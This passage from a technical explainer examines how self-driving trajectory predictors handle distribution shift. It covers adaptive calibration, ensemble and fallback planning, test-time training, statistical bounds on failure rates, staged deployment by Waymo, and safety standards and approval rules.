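$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha = \frac{q_{T+1}-q_1}{\eta\,T}$$

As long as the radius stays within fixed limits, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, and the long-run miss rate approaches $\alpha$. This holds however the traffic changes, but it doesn't guarantee the miss rate in any particular scene or short period. After a quiet hour on a motorway, the circles may be too small for the first few junctions in a town. A three-second forecast can't be checked in full until three seconds have passed, so software that makes ten forecasts per second will make about 30 more before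 the first miss can affect the radius.

*CUQDS*, by Huang, He and Miao, combines a rule of this kind with a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each forecast, so that the region can be wider in harder scenes. Its rule uses the average miss rate so far instead of only the latest result. The target was 90% coverage on the first Argoverse dataset. With four predictors, the adjustments raised coverage from 50–60% to 72–83%, which was still well short of the target after 39,472 test sequences.

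The comparison with ordinary conformal prediction is harder to interpret. For the predictor LaneGCN, coverage was 74.6% with the adaptive rule, 40.2% with a fixed radius from conformal prediction, and 49.7% with no calibration. The test scenes were Argoverse's usual validation set, which was not designed to create a distribution shift, so the fixed radius should have come much closer to 90%. The calibration errors may have been unusually small for some other reason. The experiment therefore shows that continuing to adjust the region helped, but not that it did so by correcting for distribution shift.

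### Planning for the worst network in an ensemble

A monitor is useful only if the vehicle can respond well to an alarm. Filos and colleagues use the ensemble for planning as well as detection, so the vehicle can become more cautious without waiting for an alarm. Each network in the ensemble scores every candidate path by how likely an expert would be to drive it, and the planner combines these scores.

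Suppose two networks score how closely each path resembles expert driving. Path A scores 9 and 1, and path B scores 5 and 4. A planner that ranks paths by their highest or average score chooses A, but one that uses the lowest score chooses B, because B's lowest score is 4 and A's is 1.

The researchers trained on one CARLA town and tested on CARNOVEL, a set of simulated driving tasks with road features absent from the training town. The table shows the share of trips completed without an infraction.

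| Planner | Unusual turns (70 trips) | Hills (40 trips) | Roundabouts (50 trips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, highest score | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Averaging the scores worked about as well as using the lowest one, and in roundabouts the two methods differed by only two trips out of 50. Both did better than a single network but still failed in most roundabout trips, so choosing cautiously among the ensemble's paths was often not enough. If every network models roundabouts badly, none of them may give a safe path a high score.

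For such cases, Filos and colleagues tested a version that queries an expert when disagreement exceeds a threshold and then trains on the expert's driving. In the simulator, the expert was CARLA's autopilot, and the success rate rose with the number of demonstrations. A driverless taxi would instead need a remote operator or a safe way to stop.

### Switching to constant velocity

A vehicle can also fall back on a simpler predictor. The constant-velocity model has a very small hypothesis space, so it can't learn one city's peculiarities and misapply them elsewhere. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble*, trained a second network to choose between this model and a large predictor such as MTR.

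During training, the second network receives the scene and both forecasts, and learns to prefer the one closer to the recorded future. Because it trains alongside MTR from the start, it also receives the poor forecasts that MTR makes early in training. These give it examples of failure even though all the scenes are familiar.

The table gives minADE in metres when the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

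| Predictor | Waymo → Argoverse | Argoverse → Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 6.85 | 5.03 |
| Constant velocity | 3.27 | 6.57 |
| Switching when three copies of MTR disagree | 4.19 | 6.15 |
| Switching with the learned network | 3.05 | 4.41 |
| MTR trained on the test dataset | 0.41 | 0.75 |

The learned switch did better than either predictor alone in both directions, while switching based on ensemble disagreement did worse than always using the better of the two. On Argoverse, though, most of the improvement came from constant velocity. Using it instead of MTR for every scene cut the error from 6.85 to 3.27 metres, and the learned switch reduced it by only another 7%.

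MTR's final error after transfer was surprisingly large in the experiment by Li and colleagues, at 12.9 metres on Argoverse. In *UniTraj*'s common format, it was below 4 metres after transfer from Waymo to Argoverse 2. The datasets and metrics differ somewhat, but a mismatch in data format could explain part of the gap. Such a mismatch would make the simple fallback look more valuable than it would be for a company with consistent data.

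On familiar scenes, the switch made the forecasts slightly worse because it sometimes used constant velocity when MTR was better. Alternating between two predictors could also make the forecasts unstable, a problem seen in AutoBot's forecasts in closed-loop simulation.

### Training during the drive

Test-time training continues to adjust the predictor while the vehicle drives. The recorded movements of other road users serve as labels, so three seconds after a three-second forecast, the software has a new training example from the current street.

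In *T4P*, Park, Jeong and colleagues use these examples to train the network to reduce the error of past forecasts, as in ordinary training, and to fill in hidden parts of the recorded tracks and lanes. The table gives minADE in metres over six paths. MEK is an earlier method that updates only the network's last layer.

| Trained on → tested on | Forecast | No updates | MEK | T4P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
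| INTERACTION → nuScenes | 3 s | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| INTERACTION → Lyft | 3 s | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| nuScenes → Waymo | 3 s | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| nuScenes → Lyft | 6 s | 1.12 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Waymo → Lyft | 6 s | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Waymo → nuScenes | 6 s | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

T4P reduced the error in every case, by 12% to 72%. It ran in real time at ten forecasts per second on a workstation graphics card, even when it updated the network at every opportunity.

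The fill-in task made it safer to update the whole network. In the transfer from nuScenes to Lyft, updating only the final part of the network on past forecast errors gave an error of 0.86 metres. Updating every layer this way raised the error to 0.94 metres, which suggests that training on a few recent examples damaged what the network had learned before. With the fill-in task added, updating every layer gave the lowest error, 0.78 metres.

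T4P also stores a set of learned numbers for each road user, to capture how that person drives. In the transfer from INTERACTION to Lyft, this reduced the error from 0.58 to 0.39 metres. The benefit disappeared when Park and colleagues shortened the scenes from an average of 20 seconds to about three. A vehicle can learn a driver's habits by following them for a minute, but it has no time to do this when someone appears from a side street and it must predict their path immediately.

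The main comparison measures accuracy only on the new dataset, so it doesn't show whether the updated network would still work well where it was first trained. It also uses the datasets' own tracks, while a vehicle would learn from the tracks its live tracker produces. If the tracker swaps the identities of two pedestrians, the network receives a training example in which one of them appears to jump sideways.

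### Learning from the whole fleet

Continual learning happens more slowly. Vehicles send selected recordings to the company, which retrains the predictor, tests it and sends out a new version. This takes longer than learning on board, but engineers can check the recordings, and all vehicles run the same tested software. If each vehicle updated its own network, the fleet would soon contain many different, untested predictors.

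Retraining only on new scenes can cause forgetting. Filos and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their method of learning from an expert, and Westny and colleagues found more forgetting when the datasets differed more. A common remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. Replay requires storage and longer training, and it protects only the kinds of scene in the stored examples.

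Sending only the scenes where the forecast was badly wrong can also introduce errors, because faulty tracks will be common among them. For example, if 1% of tracks contain an identity swap that always produces a large error, and the predictor is badly wrong on 2% of the remaining tracks, about a third of the recordings the company receives will show a tracking fault instead of unusual behaviour.

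Even with perfect tracks, this selection depends on what road users did next, so it distorts how common each behaviour is, just as searching logs for turns does. The company can avoid this by also collecting a random sample of ordinary drives, which preserves the true proportions.

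## From test results to a decision to deploy

Every time a company retrains its predictor on recordings from the fleet, it has to decide whether to deploy the new version. A minADE of 0.8 metres isn't enough to make that decision. The company, or an outside assessor, needs an upper limit on how often serious failures will occur on specified roads and in specified conditions. The developer should also define "serious failure" before testing, for example as a forecast that leads the planner to choose a path within a metre of another road user, to avoid the temptation to adjust the definition after seeing the results.

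### Stating the conditions

The roads and conditions in such a claim are the operational design domain (ODD). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines it as the operating conditions for which a driving system is specifically designed, including limits on place, weather, time of day and type of road. A company might choose one district, streets with speed limits up to 35 mph, day and night, and no more than light rain. Someone has to be able to check during the drive that the vehicle is still within each limit, because excluding heavy rain from the claim is pointless if the vehicle keeps driving in it.

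A tighter ODD reduces covariate shift by excluding some kinds of scene, but it leaves much of the concept shift inside the boundary because it has little effect on what people do in the remaining scenes. For example, a company that keeps its vehicles off motorways still can't stop somebody from towing a pickup backwards through the district it serves.

The next step is to check which parts of the ODD the logs cover. If the developer describes scenes by road type, traffic density, light, weather and mix of road users, with four levels of each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. If 30,000 test scenarios were spread evenly, each combination would have about 29, but real logs are much less even, so many combinations will have none. For an empty combination, the developer can record more driving, remove it from the ODD, or argue that test results from similar combinations apply to it. The LongComp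 experiments give some support to the last option, because new combinations of familiar conditions raised a network's errors much less than new conditions did. But those are average errors, and serious failures could follow a different pattern.

### No failures in 30,000 scenarios

Suppose that the predictor has no serious failure in $n$ test scenarios. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the scenarios are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

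$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 30,000 independent scenarios, it bounds the failure rate at about 1 in 10,000. A vehicle that meets 100 such scenarios an hour could therefore still have a serious failure every 100 hours.

Like the earlier bounds on the miss rate, the rule assumes i.i.d. scenarios. If the 30,000 scenarios are windows from the same drives, with the design effect of 15.7 from the earlier example, they are equivalent to only about 1,900 independent scenarios, and the bound weakens to about 1 in 640. A stricter calculation counts drives instead of windows. At 50 windows per drive, the 30,000 windows come from 600 drives, and if none of those drives contains a failure, the bound is only that at most 1 drive in 200 does.

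The bound also holds only for the mix of scenes in the test. The table splits the 30,000 scenarios, this time all assumed to be independent, across three parts of an ODD.

| Part of the ODD | Test scenarios | Failures | 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 27,000 | 0 | 1 in 9,000 |
| Night, dry | 2,700 | 0 | 1 in 900 |
| Night, rain | 300 | 0 | 1 in 100 |
| All together | 30,000 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |

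If rainy nights make up 20% of scenes in winter, they alone could raise the overall failure rate to 0.2 × 1/100, or 1 in 500, without contradicting any test result. Testing each part separately reveals this weakness but requires many scenarios. To bound the rate at 1 in 10,000 in each of 20 parts, the developer needs 30,000 scenarios from every part. For all 20 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each can have at most a 0.25% chance of being wrong, so the 3 in the formula becomes 6 and the total rises to 1.2 million scenarios.

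A single failure raises the bound for 30,000 independent scenarios from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300. If the developer fixes the fault and tests again, the retest needs new scenarios. The rule of three no longer applies to the original ones, even if the new version passes them all, because the developer has used them to choose the predictor.

Simulation can supply millions of scenarios, and the estimated failure rate is again the number of failures divided by the number of tests. In *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021) point out that this estimate is accurate only if each behaviour is as common among simulated drivers as among real ones. Small mismatches grow from step to step, and in their example the simulator underestimates the accident rate. They built a simulator to match real behaviour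 more closely, using about 8,200 hours of driving at 20 to 40 metres per second on dry roads in daylight. A good result in this simulator would support a claim about motorway driving in those conditions, but would be little evidence about the rainy nights in the table.

Under the procedure in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020), a vehicle that breaks a fixed rule in any sampled scenario fails immediately. If it breaks no rules, an assessor estimates how likely and how severe its failures would be, and compares this risk with a tolerable level. For example, a 1-in-500 rate of uncomfortable braking might be acceptable even though the same rate of near-collisions would not be.

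### Forecasting without control

In shadow mode, the new predictor runs on a vehicle that a person or an older version of the software is driving. It makes forecasts from live tracks, but nothing acts on them, and engineers later compare them with what happened. This tests the predictor on current streets and with real perception errors, at little extra risk, and can also reveal concept shift.

Shadow mode also makes it easier to get independent scenarios. If 100 vehicles each make ten drives a day and the company picks one random scene from each drive, after a month it has 30,000 scenes from separate drives. The scenes still come from the same season and streets, but they are a much better sample than 30,000 windows from 600 drives.

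The main limitation of shadow mode is that other road users respond to what the car actually does. If the older software keeps the car in its lane, the recording can't show whether the driver behind would have braked for it pulling out, as the new predictor forecast. The company can also run the new planner silently and mark every moment when it would have driven differently. Those moments matter most to the decision, but shadow mode provides the least evidence about them.

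### Release in stages

To learn how people respond to the new version, the company has to let it drive, but it can limit the possible harm by starting small. Waymo's announcements describe such a sequence. In Sacramento, Waymo (2026) began with people driving its cars manually, which would be a natural time to run a predictor in shadow mode. In a July post, Waymo (2026) described later stages planned for Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. It would remove the specialist from behind the wheel, carry only employees at first, and then open the service to the public.

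Each stage supports a claim about the next only if the two are alike. Suppose 3,000 employee trips pass without a serious failure. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is then at most about 1 in 1,000 trips, so a public service with 10,000 trips a week could still have ten serious failures a week. Employees may also travel mostly between offices and homes, while some of the public will want to leave a stadium at midnight. In the stage with a specialist, the specialist may take over before anyone can tell whether the software would have failed, so the company has to estimate in simulation what would have happened.

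Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes how the company validates its software in a new city. Waymo compares its driving there with a "proven baseline", looks for local peculiarities, refines the software where necessary, and tests it on real roads and in simulation. It claims that the local peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city". That would be good evidence that the software generalises, but the post gives neither a count of them nor a threshold that a city has to meet. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) quotes another company post, in which Waymo lists twelve release criteria, discusses performance in the intended locations and systems for catching new risks, and says that no single metric is enough.

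The company also keeps expanding in places it already serves. Waymo (2026) announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory across five of them. Each extension is a new ODD, so the company has to repeat the coverage check for the added streets, even if most resemble the old ones.

After release, the company has to watch for change. Suppose the predictor missed in 2.9% of scenes during testing and misses in 3.4% of 10,000 scenes in a later week. If the scenes are independent, the standard error is 0.17 percentage points, and the 0.5-point increase is strong evidence of a change. If the scenes are dependent, with a design effect of 15.7, the standard error is 0.67 points and the increase could easily be due to chance. Ignoring dependence therefore produces false alarms after release, and it also makes the evidence for a predictor look stronger than it is before release.

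### The mileage argument

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety before vehicles go on sale. They calculated that showing that deaths and injuries are rare enough would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Test fleets of the time would have needed decades or even centuries to drive that far.

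Traffic deaths in the United States occur at a rate of very roughly one per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, or 9.6 billion miles at the human rate, since the relative margin of error is 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. A margin of 5% requires about 150 billion miles.

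Waymo reports that its fleet had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and that its vehicles were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,026 under the human benchmark. Chance can't explain such a large difference, but its exact size depends on how well the benchmark describes human driving on the same streets at the same hours. For deaths, 270 million miles is still too few for a precise estimate. Most of this evidence was also collected after release, so it doesn't contradict Kalra and Paddock's point about what a company can know beforehand.

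Adding up miles assumes that they all come from one distribution and were driven by the same software, but the 270 million miles come from many software versions. Suppose a fleet drives 15 million miles a month and gets a new version every month. If nobody dies in a given month, that month's miles put an upper bound on the version's death rate of one per 5 million miles, about 20 times the human rate. Discarding all the earlier miles would be too strict, because most updates change little. The developer can run both versions on the same million logged scenes and find that their plans differ in, say, 1,000. Engineers can examine those 1,000 individually, and the old record is still informative about the rest. But D'Amour and colleagues found that two networks can agree on logged scenes and disagree in unfamiliar ones, so this comparison can't show that the old record fully applies to the new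 version.

A new city weakens the evidence in a similar way. Waymo counts 14 cities with driverless public service, while its safety analysis covers five metropolitan areas. The sample size for predicting whether the next city will cause trouble is closer to 14 than to 270 million. Even if none of the 14 had caused trouble, and the next were drawn at random from the same kind of city, the 95% upper bound on the share of troublesome cities would be 19%. Companies don't choose cities at random, and if they start with easier ones, the true share among the remaining cities could be higher.

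### Standards and approval rules

Industry standards don't specify how many scenarios or miles of testing are enough. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as those caused by a wrong forecast from a network that is working as designed. The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable remaining risk, then evaluates known and unknown scenarios separately. The 2022 edition, which ISO lists as current but due for revision, added a clause on activities after release.

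ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, is mainly about machine learning and gives more attention to training data. It treats a dataset as needing its own safety analysis, requirements, validation and maintenance. It also covers field data collection, periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument, and the retraining and re-approval of networks. A developer who followed it seriously would have to explain which parts of the ODD the logs leave out, though the standard doesn't make the recordings needed to fill those gaps any cheaper. ISO has marked this first edition for revision too.

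UL 4600, a US standard now in its third edition, is built around the safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a given use in a specified environment. Anyone making this argument for a predictor would have to state and defend the assumption that the test scenarios resemble those in service.

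The EU type-approval regulation is binding for fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. Manufacturers must show that their safety concept addresses the relevant traffic scenarios, and must report data from vehicles in use. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) notes that the regulation's acceptance criteria are specific to the operational design domain (ODD) and use human driving as the baseline. The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as a higher "overall level of risk" than manual driving in comparable services and situations. On a loose reading, a vehicle could meet this standard by being much safer than human drivers in ordinary traffic, even if it were much less safe on rainy nights, so a careful assessor should ask for separate results for each part of the ODD.

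A UN forum approved broader rules in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists audited safety management, credible test environments and continuous monitoring among the requirements. Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on these, and on the safety case, than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but a United Nations notice (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object to the new Regulation No. 185, so that regulation can't enter into force before the end of January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the US safety regulator, NHTSA, is still collecting comments on voluntary guidance.

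### Conditions that nobody listed

A sceptic can object that coverage testing addresses only conditions somebody thought of. An ODD table with all 1,024 cells filled still has no cell for a pickup towed backwards, and the next unexpected case will be different again.

This objection holds for checklists but is weaker against random samples. If the company picks scenes at random from ordinary service, unlisted conditions appear in the sample as often as they occur on the road. The rule of three then covers them, although it can't rule out hazards rarer than its bound.

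The company can also estimate how often future drives will include kinds of unusual events that it hasn't yet seen. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, crediting Alan Turing with the idea. Suppose engineers sort the unusual events from 20,000 drives into kinds, and 40 kinds occur on exactly one drive. Then about 40/20,000 of future drives, or one in 500, will include a kind that is new to the log. This again requires the drives to be independent draws from the conditions in service. Counting windows instead of drives would make the estimate badly wrong, because a tram that stays in view for a minute appears in dozens of windows and no longer counts as seen once. The estimate also doesn't indicate which new kinds will be dangerous.

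For those, the remaining option is to limit the damage. Wang and colleagues propose a cycle in which vehicles detect unfamiliar conditions, judge how serious they are, fall back on safer behaviour, and store the data for the next round of training. Detection is the weakest step, because monitors have done poorly on real traffic from new cities. Some hazards will therefore be discovered only when they cause a failure. A fleet that drives 15 million miles a month will typically meet a once-in-10-million-mile hazard within weeks. Other vehicles may then repeat the failure, as happened with the towed pickup in Phoenix, until the company notices it and restricts or updates the fleet.
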